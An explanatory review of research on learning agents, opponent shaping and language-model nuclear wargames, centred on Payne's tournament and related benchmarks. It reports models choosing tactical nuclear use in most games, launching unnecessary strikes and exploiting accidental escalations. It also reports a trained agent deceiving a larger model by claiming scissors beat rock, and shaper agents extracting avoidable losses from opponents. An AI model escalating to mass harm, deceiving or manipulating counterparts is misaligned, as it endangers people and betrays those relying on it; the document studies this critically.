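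The agents learned from a store of recent experience. By default, the program kept the last 100,000 steps, or 100 games, and deleted older records. If an agent attacked once per game and one attack in 1,000 caused a catastrophe, the store would contain a catastrophe only about 10% of the time. An agent could therefore experience a catastrophe and later train on data that no longer included it. Agents with a store ten times larger fired less, but the researchers thought this was because those agents had learned to dodge the beam.

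### Agents that anticipate an opponent's learning

In ordinary training, an agent treats its opponent as part of its environment. Two agents trained this way usually end up betraying each other in every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because neither learns that its behaviour affects what the other will learn. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced LOLA, a method that takes this effect into account.

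If θ₁ and θ₂ are the settings of the two agents' policies, an ordinary agent changes θ₁ to reduce its loss L₁(θ₁, θ₂), which is the negative of its payoff. A LOLA agent instead reduces

L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the change it expects the opponent's next learning step to make. That change depends partly on θ₁, so the agent can choose its behaviour for what it will teach the opponent. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, as *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) recounts, LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat, usually cooperating when the other agent had cooperated and betraying it when it had not.

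The prisoner's dilemma from the section on formal models shows how strong such a policy has to be. Mutual restraint gives each player 3 points and mutual attack gives each 1, while a player who attacks alone gets 4 and one who holds back alone gets 0. A player who holds back for one round therefore loses 1 point whatever the opponent does. If this makes the opponent more likely to hold back in the next round by some amount d, the player gains 3 × d points in that round. With a weight of 0.9 on the next round, restraint is the better choice if 2.7 × d is greater than 1, so d has to be more than 37 percentage points. If the opponent reacts less strongly, ordinary training will push the player towards attacking.

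This is deterrence by small, repeated penalties. The opponent earns less when it is punished, so it changes its policy. A weapon that ends the game can't deter an opponent this way, because there are no later rounds in which the opponent could act differently.

### Chicken and the danger of overconfidence

An agent that expects to shape its opponent may also take too many risks. LOLA agents assume that their opponent is an ordinary learner, so when two of them meet, each expects the other to adapt, which researchers have called "arrogant".

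*COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) tested several methods of this kind in a game of chicken where a crash was catastrophic for both players. Agents trained with the original version of LOLA, which approximates the formula above, crashed, as did agents trained with a modified version meant to be more stable. Agents trained with LOLA without the approximation, or with the paper's own method, swerved when they assumed that their opponents would learn in large steps.

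The program gave these agents the full payoffs of the game and each other's policies, so every update took the loss from a crash into account, even if they hadn't crashed before. Some of them still crashed, which shows that including a loss in training isn't enough to make agents avoid it. The paper's method removes the false assumption that the opponent is an ordinary learner, but Willi and colleagues found that shaping could still be arrogant.

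*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied the same idea to a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. One copy updated its policy after every 20-round game. The other, the "shaper", updated only after five games, so it could learn how its behaviour had changed its opponent. When two ordinary learners played chicken, one always ended up going straight while the other swerved, but which one went straight varied between runs. They averaged 2 points per round. When one player was a shaper, it always stopped swerving early in training, and it earned 2.98 points per round to its opponent's 1.01.

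The shaper won by leaving the other agent to avoid a crash, as Schelling would have expected. A deadlier crash might have strengthened the shaper's position or made the tactic too risky. The researchers varied the prompts, the opponents' initial behaviour and the length of the games, but not the severity of a crash.

Its success in the prisoner's dilemma is perhaps more worrying. The shaper earned 3.96 points per round and its opponent only 0.10, although the opponent could have guaranteed at least 1 by betraying every time. So a shaper can lead a learning agent to accept losses it could easily avoid. The same method can also help both sides. In a stag hunt, 90% of ordinary pairs hunted hares and the average payoff was 1.30, but with a shaper both agents learned to hunt the stag and earned 3.96.

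### Language models that learn to punish

Some newer experiments come closer to showing that training can produce deterrence. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) first trained models from several families against themselves with ordinary reward learning. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models started out fairly cooperative, but the reward favoured betrayal, and training made them greedy despite whatever restraint they had acquired from text.

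The researchers then tried a method called Advantage Alignment on a model with 7 billion parameters. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the agent's average. The method gives each action a bonus equal to the sum of the agent's recent advantages, multiplied by the action's advantage to the opponent and by a constant. For example, if the constant is 1 and the agent's recent advantages add up to −3 because its opponent has been exploiting it, an action that helps the opponent by 2 gets a bonus of −6, and one that hurts the opponent by 2 gets +6. If the agent has been doing well, the signs reverse. Training therefore encourages the agent to help an opponent that has treated it well and to hurt one that has exploited it.

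They tested the result in several games, including one in which two players exchange messages and then divide some coins. The coins are worth 10 each to one player and 1 each to the other, and the roles change between rounds. Both do best over time if the coins always go to whoever values them more. The table shows average points per round.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's points | Second agent's points |
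|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

A greedy agent earns 50.6 against an opponent that never punishes and only 30.0 against one that does. To test whether a learner would respond to this difference, the researchers trained a new agent against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, and the new agent learned to cooperate. They also trained an agent against the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. That agent learned to exploit the larger model, sometimes by insisting that scissors beat rock in the rock-paper-scissors game that decided who valued the coins more.

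The new agent in the first case was deterred in the full sense, since it gave up a tempting action because of how its opponent would respond. But it had already experienced the punishment many times. The last row of the table shows that the punishing agent took more than its share from partners who couldn't punish it. The method is also unreliable. Two of eight training runs produced greedy agents, and all three attempts with a different model, Olmo 3, failed.

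Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got a similar result without building reciprocity into the training method. Their agents, small networks that could remember the whole game, played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy. The agents learned to cooperate with each other. Agents that trained only against another learner ended up betraying each other, and so did agents told who their opponent was.

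The explanation involves extortion, a strategy in which an agent makes cooperation its opponent's best choice but keeps most of the benefit for itself. An agent that has played against many strategies learns to adapt to its opponent within a game, which makes it easy to extort. When the researchers froze such an agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it. But when two extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. This fits the idea that an agent with power over its opponent will exploit it unless the opponent has similar power, in which case both show restraint.

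In these games, though, the worst an opponent can do is lower the payoff for a few rounds, and neither team varied how severe the punishment could be. Their results show that agents can learn to respect a threat they experience often and survive. Deadlier weapons could make this harder to learn, because an agent would have fewer chances to suffer the consequences and adjust.

### What a language model knows about catastrophe

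A language model in a wargame has been trained on a great deal of text about wars, threats and deterrence. This avoids the sampling problem, because the model can respond to a catastrophe that has never happened to it or to anyone else.

Models seem to draw on this material even when nobody asks them to. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In one version they disguised the game, for example as a negotiation over trade protocols, and avoided game-theory terms, but the models still wrote game-theoretic strategies. When the researchers described the game openly and asked for a cooperative or neutral strategy, the models mostly wrote strategies close to tit-for-tat.

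An agent can know about punishment without using it well. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest in which agents built on a language model did moderately well at negotiation but struggled to persuade others or enforce norms. Both studies used models from 2024, so current models may do better.

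Training on text can also teach a model to react to the wording of a threat without comparing the loss with anything. A model learns which words tend to follow which, so a phrase such as "catastrophic losses" may lead it to act like a careful diplomat or, as some researchers suspect, like a character in a story where a crisis escalates. The model could also make the comparison, since the arithmetic is easy for a current model. An observer can't tell from its choice alone whether it did.

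The payoff-scaling experiment by Han and colleagues suggests that the way payoffs are described strongly affects how models behave. Across ten penalty sizes, with the incentives unchanged, cooperation rates ranged from 27% to 91% for Grok 4.20 and from 37% to 45% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the least sensitive of the five models. Most of the change came when the penalties were small. Cooperation followed no consistent pattern as they grew from ordinary to very large, so the results give no general reason to expect bigger numbers to make models more careful.

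Han and colleagues offer four possible explanations, which could all be partly true:

- The rest of the prompt, including a story about a criminal interrogation, stayed the same while the penalties changed, so its relative influence may have varied.
- Models may process fractions such as 0.06 differently from whole numbers.
- Each company's later training may have shaped its model's responses.
- Models may have learned a distorted version of how people react to stakes.

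*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) describes an earlier version of the test, run on three other models with no moral language in the prompt. Neutral wording can help address the first explanation but not the others.

The same paper also reports that, in all five models, the next move depended more on the model's own previous move than on its opponent's. Qwen3 was more likely to cooperate after its opponent betrayed it than after its opponent cooperated. If retaliation has so little effect on a model's next move, the threat of it may not have much effect either.

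### Telling the two apart

A model might stop attacking when the loss rises from 100 to 1,000 because it weighed the loss, or merely because it reacted to a large number. The prompts below would help to show which. Each prompt offers a guaranteed gain for attacking and gives the exact chance of a catastrophe.

| Gain from attack | Chance and size of loss | Value of attacking compared with holding back | If the model weighs the loss | If it reacts to a large number |
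|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% chance of 100 | +4 | Attacks | Attacks |
| 5 | 1% chance of 1,000 | −5 | Holds back | Holds back |
| 5 | 0.1% chance of 1,000 | +4 | Attacks | Holds back |
| 50 | 1% chance of 1,000 | +40 | Attacks | Holds back |
| 5 | 1% chance of 1,000, whatever it does | +5 | Attacks | Holds back |

The first two prompts alone couldn't distinguish the explanations. The third and fourth can, although a model that strongly dislikes risk might also hold back there. The last prompt avoids this problem. Holding back does nothing to prevent the loss, so a model that becomes more cautious there is reacting to the mention of a catastrophe.

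The researcher could also look for the size of loss at which the model stops attacking. With a gain of 5 and a 1% chance of catastrophe, a model that maximizes its average payoff should stop once the loss exceeds 500. If the gain doubles, that threshold should rise to 1,000. A cautious model would stop at a smaller loss, but its threshold should still rise with the gain. As a further check, the researcher could change the wording but leave the numbers in place, for example by calling a loss of 1,000 "a setback" and a loss of 10 "a catastrophe".

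These prompts need to state the chance of retaliation, because a model may take a loss seriously and still doubt that it will happen. In Payne's simulated crises, a strong arsenal alone was not enough to make a threat work, and the few threats that worked came from models that had already shown they would follow through.

Passing these tests would show that a model can weigh a loss described in a prompt, but further training could stop it from doing so. Piche and colleagues' models, for example, were cooperative at first and became less so with further training. Researchers should therefore repeat the tests after any reward training, especially if that training clipped the losses or never included them.

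## Language models as opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis

Payne's tournament put language models in charge of two nuclear-armed states, each able to retaliate, and let them play through a long crisis. The players were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The players and scenarios varied while the weapons stayed the same, so the results can show how these models behaved with nuclear weapons, but not whether deadlier weapons would have made them more careful.

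### The rules of the game

The two fictional states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has 1,944 warheads and a small army, while State Beta has 347 warheads and a much larger army. Three of the seven scenarios have no deadline. One tests a state's leadership of an alliance, and in the other two a rising power challenges a declining one. The remaining four have deadlines of 12 to 20 turns and involve a race for scarce minerals, a military standoff, a government facing overthrow and a feared first strike.

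In each turn, both models make their forecasts, public announcements and private choices at the same time. Neither sees the other's announcement until the turn is over, so a threat can influence only later turns.

The models choose from 30 options. They read a description of each one but don't see its value.

| Kind of action | Number of options | Values | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concessions | 8 | −95 to −5 | Pull back from forward outposts |
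| Return to the starting position | 1 | 0 | Move all forces back to where they were before the crisis |
| Diplomatic, economic and conventional pressure | 11 | 3 to 100 | Launch a full-scale conventional assault |
| Nuclear signals and threats | 4 | 125 to 350 | Deploy tactical nuclear weapons near the front |
| Limited nuclear use | 3 | 450 to 725 | Strike a military target with a tactical weapon |
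| Threats against cities | 2 | 850 and 950 | Target major cities and demand surrender |
| All-out nuclear war | 1 | 1,000 | Attack the capital and population centres |

The player whose action has the higher value gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two values. A lead of five points wins the game outright. Otherwise, the player with more territory at the end wins. Fighting also wears down both sides' forces, and an accident rule sometimes replaces a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one.

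### What the models did

By Payne's count, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games, and at least one threatened cities in 76%. The figures for individual models imply that both sides used tactical weapons in 12 games and only one side did in eight. The remaining game, between two copies of GPT-5.2, never went beyond nuclear signalling.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
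|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached 450 or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached 850 or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games in which it reached all-out war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The 95% figure may be slightly too high because it includes every action with a value of 450 or more, so a player that only threatened cities would count as having used a tactical weapon. Payne mentions three cases in which a model made such a threat before anyone had used nuclear weapons. Even if all three were in different games and no player in them used a nuclear weapon later, tactical use would still have occurred in most games.

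All-out war happened three times, always between GPT-5.2 and Gemini in a scenario with a deadline. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and the accident rule raised it to 1,000, the value for all-out war.

No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, though losing models sometimes used less force. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7% of choices. In *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne told Axios that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold".

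### A game that rewards escalation

Some of this behaviour follows from the scoring. If an opponent launches a major conventional operation, which has a value of 80, a player that returns to its starting position falls behind by 80, one that makes the smallest concession falls behind by 85, and one that uses a tactical nuclear weapon comes out ahead by 370. Because both sides move at once, neither can make a concession conditional on getting one in return. The game also has no rule for ending a crisis by agreement, so a player that concedes loses territory and gains nothing unless the opponent chooses to concede too.

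Another rule makes the first use of a nuclear weapon especially valuable. When the program works out territory, a threat against cities counts as only 350 until someone has used a nuclear weapon, and counts in full afterwards. Against an opponent at 80, the threat puts a player ahead by 270 before the first nuclear strike and by 770 after it. Payne added this rule to preserve the importance of the nuclear threshold, but it also gives a player that wants to threaten cities a reason to use a nuclear weapon before making the threat.

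A knockout can also prevent retaliation. Both of GPT-5.2's accidental all-out attacks came on the last turn, so Gemini had no chance to hit back. Alpha's forces are supposed to be good at surviving an attack, but that doesn't help a victim if the game ends before its next move. In the formal models' terms, an attacker that expects a knockout has little reason to fear a second strike.

*AI goes nuclear* (2026) reports that a senior researcher at the RAND Corporation also questioned whether the simulation's design encouraged escalation. The wording of the prompts may have contributed to the escalation. A commenter in nick238's Hacker News thread on *Shall we play a game?* found a line in Payne's published code telling the models that nuclear options "could be important strategic tools when vital interests are at stake". The scenario prompts also include warnings that a state would lose its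 allies or its independence if it backed down.

The scoring rewarded escalation, but it can't fully explain the results, because the models differed in how readily they escalated under the same scoring. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly held back while it lost. In its game against itself, neither copy went above nuclear signalling in 40 turns, although one side was slowly losing territory.

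### What a deadline did to GPT-5.2

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, and won six of eight when there was one. If deadlines made no difference, there would be only about a 3% chance of all six wins falling in the deadline games. This is fairly good evidence of a difference between the two groups, even with so few games. GPT-5.2 also crossed the tactical threshold in every game with a deadline, but in only one of six without one, counting each side of its game against itself separately.

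This is weaker evidence that the deadline itself caused the change, because Payne didn't run the same scenario with and without a deadline. Several of the deadline scenarios also had higher stakes. In the regime survival scenario, defeat means the destruction of the political system, and the models are told that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the effect of time can't be fully separated from the effect of the scenarios' content.

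Payne's explanation is that training taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation unless the pressure was great enough. Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give more of the kinds they rate highly. If raters preferred diplomatic answers, the model could have learned to value restraint even in a game where it is a disadvantage. GPT-5.2 seems to have kept some of that restraint under a deadline. When it chose a campaign of tactical strikes in the regime survival scenario, it said it would avoid population centres.

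A simpler explanation is that the incentives changed. In the formal models, peace is valuable largely because it continues. Near a deadline, a losing player has no later turns in which to recover and less reason to fear retaliation. GPT-5.2 gave similar reasoning on the final turn of the mineral race, writing that nuclear use could bring retaliation but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". Some people in the rocket game also struck in the last round. Both explanations could be right, and a researcher could begin to separate them by adding a deadline to a scenario that originally had none.

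Payne also argues that GPT-5.2 lost the games without a deadline, despite having 57% of the two sides' combined nuclear power, because its opponents didn't believe it would use its nuclear weapons. This fits Schelling's distinction between having a weapon and being willing to use it. But the advantage was modest, and in the sample briefing that Payne reproduces, the side with 57% of nuclear power has only 39% of conventional power. GPT-5.2 could have lost because it was weaker in conventional fighting, which was the kind it was willing to do. Its defeats show that a nuclear advantage didn't guarantee success, but they don't establish that the advantage made no difference.

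### Did nuclear threats work?

Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions that had a following turn, and after 18% of those at the tactical threshold or above (an appendix gives 4 out of 28, or 14%). *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a summary for general readers, applies the 25% figure to tactical use, but in the paper that figure also covers signals and threats. Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred opponents and that the models used nuclear weapons mainly to compel them.

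The 25% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents de-escalated after conventional actions. A rate of 10% would suggest that nuclear actions made de-escalation more likely, while a rate of 40% would suggest they made it less likely. Payne doesn't report this rate, but someone could calculate it from the full public record of the games. They would still have to account for nuclear actions tending to happen in more intense moments of a crisis.

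De-escalation is also the wrong measure of deterrence. If one side threatens to retaliate against a nuclear strike and the other keeps fighting with conventional weapons, the threat may have worked. A count of de-escalations would still classify it as a failure, because the opponent did not reduce its level of force. Payne's analysis of 285 conditional threats has the same problem. Opponents de-escalated after 27% of them and "maintained or escalated" after the rest, so the 73% that look like failures include every case in which the opponent kept its level of force the same. GPT-5.2 also made 241 of the 285 threats, so the overall rate mostly reflects how opponents responded to that one model.

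The tactical figures leave out strikes that ended a game, since these had no next turn. With only 28 cases, an observed rate of 14% is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 33%.

More importantly, a game that begins with a crisis can't show deterrence preventing one. Suppose that 100 governments consider starting a dispute and fear of nuclear war stops 90 of them. The other 10 go ahead, and 8 of their disputes escalate. Someone who studied only those 10 disputes would see deterrence fail 80% of the time, although it prevented escalation in 92 of the 100 cases. In Payne's game, one state is always the aggressor and neither can avoid the dispute. To see whether nuclear weapons prevent crises, researchers would need to give the models a peaceful starting point, something to lose by ending the peace, and the option of never challenging the other state.

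### Models that played themselves

Two copies of Claude that considered each other credible reached the nuclear level by turn 4 and finished their game by turn 7. Payne calls this a "credibility trap," in which each side believes the other's threats and both escalate faster instead of holding back. The other two games of this kind don't support a general rule.

| Players | How credible each side found the other | First turn at the nuclear level | Length of game |
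|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | High | 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | High | 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini and Gemini | Low | 1 | 9 turns |

The pair with low credibility reached the nuclear level soonest, and the two pairs with high credibility behaved in opposite ways. "Nuclear level" must include signalling here, since the copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond it. Each pairing played only one game, and the scenarios were not all the same, so even the contrast between Claude and GPT-5.2 could be partly due to the scenarios.

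The Claude game shows how a threat could win. On turn 5, one copy was down by almost four points and reasoned that it couldn't win a conventional contest. On turn 7, it threatened the other side's cities while its opponent made only a lesser nuclear threat, and it won outright. In a real crisis, the opponent could have answered that threat. In the game, both sides chose at the same time, and the gap between their choices helped decide the outcome.

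The alliance scenario allows a better comparison because three different pairs played it with the same arsenals. Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns. GPT-5.2 and Claude escalated to a nuclear attack on a homeland military base, while two copies of GPT-5.2 went no further than signalling. This suggests that a weapon's effect depends heavily on which models hold it, although one game per pair can't show how consistent those differences are.

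### Fear of a first strike

In the scenario closest to the preemptive motive in the formal models, the prompt cites intelligence reports that the opponent is preparing a massive nuclear attack. It adds that the side that strikes first will probably survive and the other faces annihilation. Two games between GPT-5.2 and Gemini in this scenario ended in all-out war within about five turns. In one, Gemini deliberately attacked because it believed its chance to strike first was disappearing.

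Claude began the same scenario by returning to its starting position. It reasoned that the intelligence was only moderately reliable and that acting on a mistake could start the war it was trying to prevent. Gemini, its opponent, also de-escalated at first, though Claude later escalated and won. An agent that doubts the warning can wait even when the first-strike advantage is large, as the formal models predict for a player that thinks an attack is unlikely. The game can't show how Claude would have behaved if it had believed the warning.

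### The accident rule

Any action at 125 or above could escalate by accident, with a chance of 5%, 10% or 15% depending on whether the model had rated the risk of miscalculation as low, medium or high. An accident moved the action up by one to three rungs, and only the player that had the accident knew it was unintended. Oddly, a model that recognized the danger of a situation was therefore more likely to have an accident in it.

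Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, 46 times in all. A player that took nuclear-level actions for 10 turns, at a 10% risk per turn, had a 65% chance of at least one accident. But an accident could turn into all-out war only if the player was already near the top of the ladder. At 950, any accident led to all-out war, because only one rung remained. At 725, it took the maximum jump of three rungs. GPT-5.2 had chosen 950 and 725, both short of all-out war, but a single accident from either could cause one.

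*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the design and interpretation of this rule. The ratio in its title comes from the two accidental wars and the one that Gemini chose. Payne set the accident rate, so the ratio doesn't measure how often real accidents would start wars. At a tenth of that rate, the tournament would probably have had one all-out war instead of three.

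The models' responses to accidents are more informative. Payne's prompts invited them to consider telling the opponent that an accidental escalation had been unintended, but none did. Some tried to exploit the accident instead. After one, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it was unpredictable, which could be useful. Opponents usually assumed accidents were deliberate and blamed the other leader's character. Fear can grow this way between players that never intended to go so far. An honest explanation might not have helped, since the opponent had no way to check it.

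### Does this fit the stability–instability paradox?

The models often used tactical nuclear weapons but rarely went to all-out war. This looks like what the paradox predicts, with the largest weapons deterring only the worst kind of war. Payne describes a firebreak, a line the models were reluctant to cross, between limited nuclear use and general war. Most human strategists would put that line before the first use of any nuclear weapon.

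Other studies have found a similar gap. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay describes using a language model to simulate future wars between the United States and China hundreds of times. The simulated sides tended to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose a regional war, well before their own survival was at stake, and that use usually stayed limited. Keay's exercises with human participants pointed to the same threshold. But Keay gave the model selected doctrine, historical cases and wargaming material and required it to weigh escalation against restraint, so it may have reproduced the limits described in that material.

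Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models what a state should do in 76 nuclear crises, with options ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers and making nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. These models chose nuclear use much less often than Payne's did, but threats were again more common than the most extreme action.

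The gap alone doesn't establish the paradox, because Payne didn't run the same crises without the possibility of all-out war.

A reluctance to kill civilians could also explain the pattern. The description of all-out war mentions attacks on population centres, while the description of limited nuclear use mentions a military target. A model that had learned in training to avoid mass killing would choose limited use more often even if nobody could retaliate. GPT-5.2's repeated promises to spare civilians fit this explanation. Claude's behaviour is harder to classify. It often threatened cities but never chose all-out war, and it said that such threats would show resolve without using strategic weapons. A player might prefer threats because it feared retaliation, because it had moral concerns or because threats were enough to win.

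The evidence on whether models distinguish tactical from strategic weapons is also mixed. In some of their crises, Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and raising either a tactical or a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. Only two of the eight models answered the two versions significantly differently. So the firebreak in Payne's games may depend partly on how the options were described.

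GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, and also in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, where the armed player faces an opponent that can't retaliate. It launched in at least 93% of runs there, even when it was already winning. The opponent's inability to retaliate could explain why GPT-5.2 was less restrained than in the other two studies. The goal it was given could also explain the difference, because the prompt described a board game and said that the country's leaders expected to win.

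### What the models may have learned from strategists

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, the political scientists Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie (2026) criticize how commentators interpreted Payne's results. Human players in a wargame have to make decisions under pressure and afterwards discuss how they made them. Panda and Reddie argue that treating a game between language models as a substitute for such a wargame is a "category error", because the game produces data about language models and little evidence of how people would behave in a nuclear crisis.

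This is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict what a president would do. It matters less for predicting what AI agents would do, because then the models' own behaviour is the subject. Payne makes a similar distinction by presenting the results partly as a study of "machine psychology". Panda and Reddie accept that use, though they warn against reading too much into highly stylized games.

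They also offer an explanation for the escalation. Language models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, much of which concerns threats, commitment and resolve. Schelling, Kahn and Jervis wrote about how a state can make others believe it will fight. Much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war after limited use, or how to accept defeat when the alternative is general nuclear war. Official statements add to the imbalance, since governments that want to deter others have a reason to exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Officials' private doubts rarely become public, so models have little chance to learn from them. Panda and Reddie call this explanation plausible but admit that nobody can say with much certainty how much each of these influences affects a model.

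If they are right, training on deterrence theory could make AI agents worse at deterrence. Governments publish threats hoping never to have to carry them out. A model trained on many such threats may learn that a leader in a crisis is supposed to escalate, without learning that most of the threats were meant to prevent a war.

The language experiment in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* gives this idea some indirect support. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched an unnecessary nuclear strike in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Gemini Pro 3.1 did so in 53% of runs in English and 13% in Japanese. Claude also received an English prompt with an instruction to reason in either English or Japanese, to test whether the language of the prompt or the language of the reasoning mattered more. It launched 93% of the time when it reasoned in English and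 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral costs and civilian deaths, which the prompt did not mention.

One possible reason is that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons contains more about their victims. But nobody has checked this against the models' training data, and five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever language they used. The instruction to reason in English also more than doubled Claude's launch rate compared with the original English prompt, so small changes in wording can matter a lot.

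Published writing on strategy can't fully explain Payne's results either. The three models probably learned from much of the same literature, yet they behaved very differently, as Payne notes in answer to the objection that the Cold War setting led them to imitate history. Their later training must also matter. Panda and Reddie seem to have misread the study on this point. They say Payne suggests that RLHF produces escalation, but Payne suggests that it made GPT-5.2 restrained and that a deadline could overcome that restraint.

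Two other explanations concern what the models may lack. Payne suggests that the human taboo on nuclear weapons may depend partly on fear, which helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962 and which a model may not have. The nuclear policy scholar Tong Zhao, quoted in Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026), suggested that models may not understand "stakes" as people do. We can't tell from Payne's scoring whether either explanation is right, because a model that fully understood how terrible a nuclear war would be could still choose one in a game where it gains territory and nobody dies.

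### Calibration and newer models

Payne argues for using language models to simulate nuclear crises, not to make nuclear decisions. Models can play thousands of games across many scenarios, which would be impossible with governments and very expensive with human volunteers. Researchers could use these games to look for situations in which deterrence might break down. Payne adds that they would first have to calibrate the simulations by learning where a model's choices resemble people's and where they differ.

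No two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a war in which both used nuclear weapons, so nobody can calibrate a model against one. Researchers could start with situations where human results exist. In the rocket game, for example, people struck less often when they couldn't see each other's weapons. If models showed a similar difference, we would have somewhat more reason to trust simulations of how secrecy affects people. For predicting how AI agents will behave, it matters less whether they resemble people than whether they behave the same way when the game is repeated or moved to a more realistic setting.

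Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crises. For 21% of the crises, GPT-5.2 recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Payne's games involve many decisions in a row, each affecting the next, so a repeat of the same game could easily have a different winner or level of violence.

Newer models have replaced the three that Payne tested, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the tournament with the newer ones. The closest evidence comes from different games. In one, League and Dawson expected escalation after reading Payne's study, but their AI players at first found ways out of the crisis.

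Researchers could also repeat the tournament with different weapons. If the true rate of all-out war is the 14% seen in Payne's tournament, and a deadlier arsenal would cut it to 7%, they would need about 300 games with each arsenal to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

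## Experiments that change the weapons, the goals or the rules

Payne kept the weapons the same in every game, but League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, changed them. They had AI players lead two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, through a military crisis over an old border dispute. The players set their own goals and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They avoided war but carried out some nuclear demonstrations.

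League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, which shifted the balance slightly in its favour. The players again found ways out of the crisis, this time without demonstrations. In the third case, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were used.

Escalation appeared to depend on the goal and not on the weapons. League and Dawson suggest that escalation in AI wargames may come from the game's objectives rather than the models' disposition. But they ran each case only a few times, and they say they can't rule out Panda and Reddie's explanation, in a War on the Rocks essay, that escalation comes from the text models learn from.

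Results from only a few runs can easily vary by chance. If each case were run three times, seeing no nuclear attacks would be compatible with a true attack rate of up to about 63%. And if players carried out demonstrations in half of all games, with or without new weapons, there would be a one in eight chance of seeing none in three games.

League and Dawson also don't say whether Red kept its extra weapons in the third case. If it did, they never tested the aggressive goal with the original arsenal, and nuclear use may have required both the goal and the extra weapons.

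Adding tactical weapons only to Red's side gave it some options for limited use and a small advantage, but an all-out war would presumably have been about as destructive as before. The peaceful result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if all-out war became ten times worse.

The goal is likely to matter because a player ordered to settle the dispute on its terms fails if it accepts a return to the old border, which a player that sets its own agenda can accept. Most ways out of the crisis therefore look like defeats to the player under orders. In terms of the formal models, the order makes a successful attack more valuable and continued peace less valuable. Payne's rules had a similar effect because they awarded territory to whichever side escalated further.

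### Attack or wait

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler game and ran it often enough to measure the effect of each change. In every period, two agents running on the same language model choose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing. The game ends after the first period with an attack, or after 10 periods if neither agent attacks. The agents know only that the number of periods is unknown.

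Chupilkin compared this baseline with three variations: adding a third agent, telling the agents there would be exactly 10 periods, and letting them send public messages. Four models each played 20 games of each version, or 320 games in all. The table shows the share of games that ended in an attack.

| Model | Baseline | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
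| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

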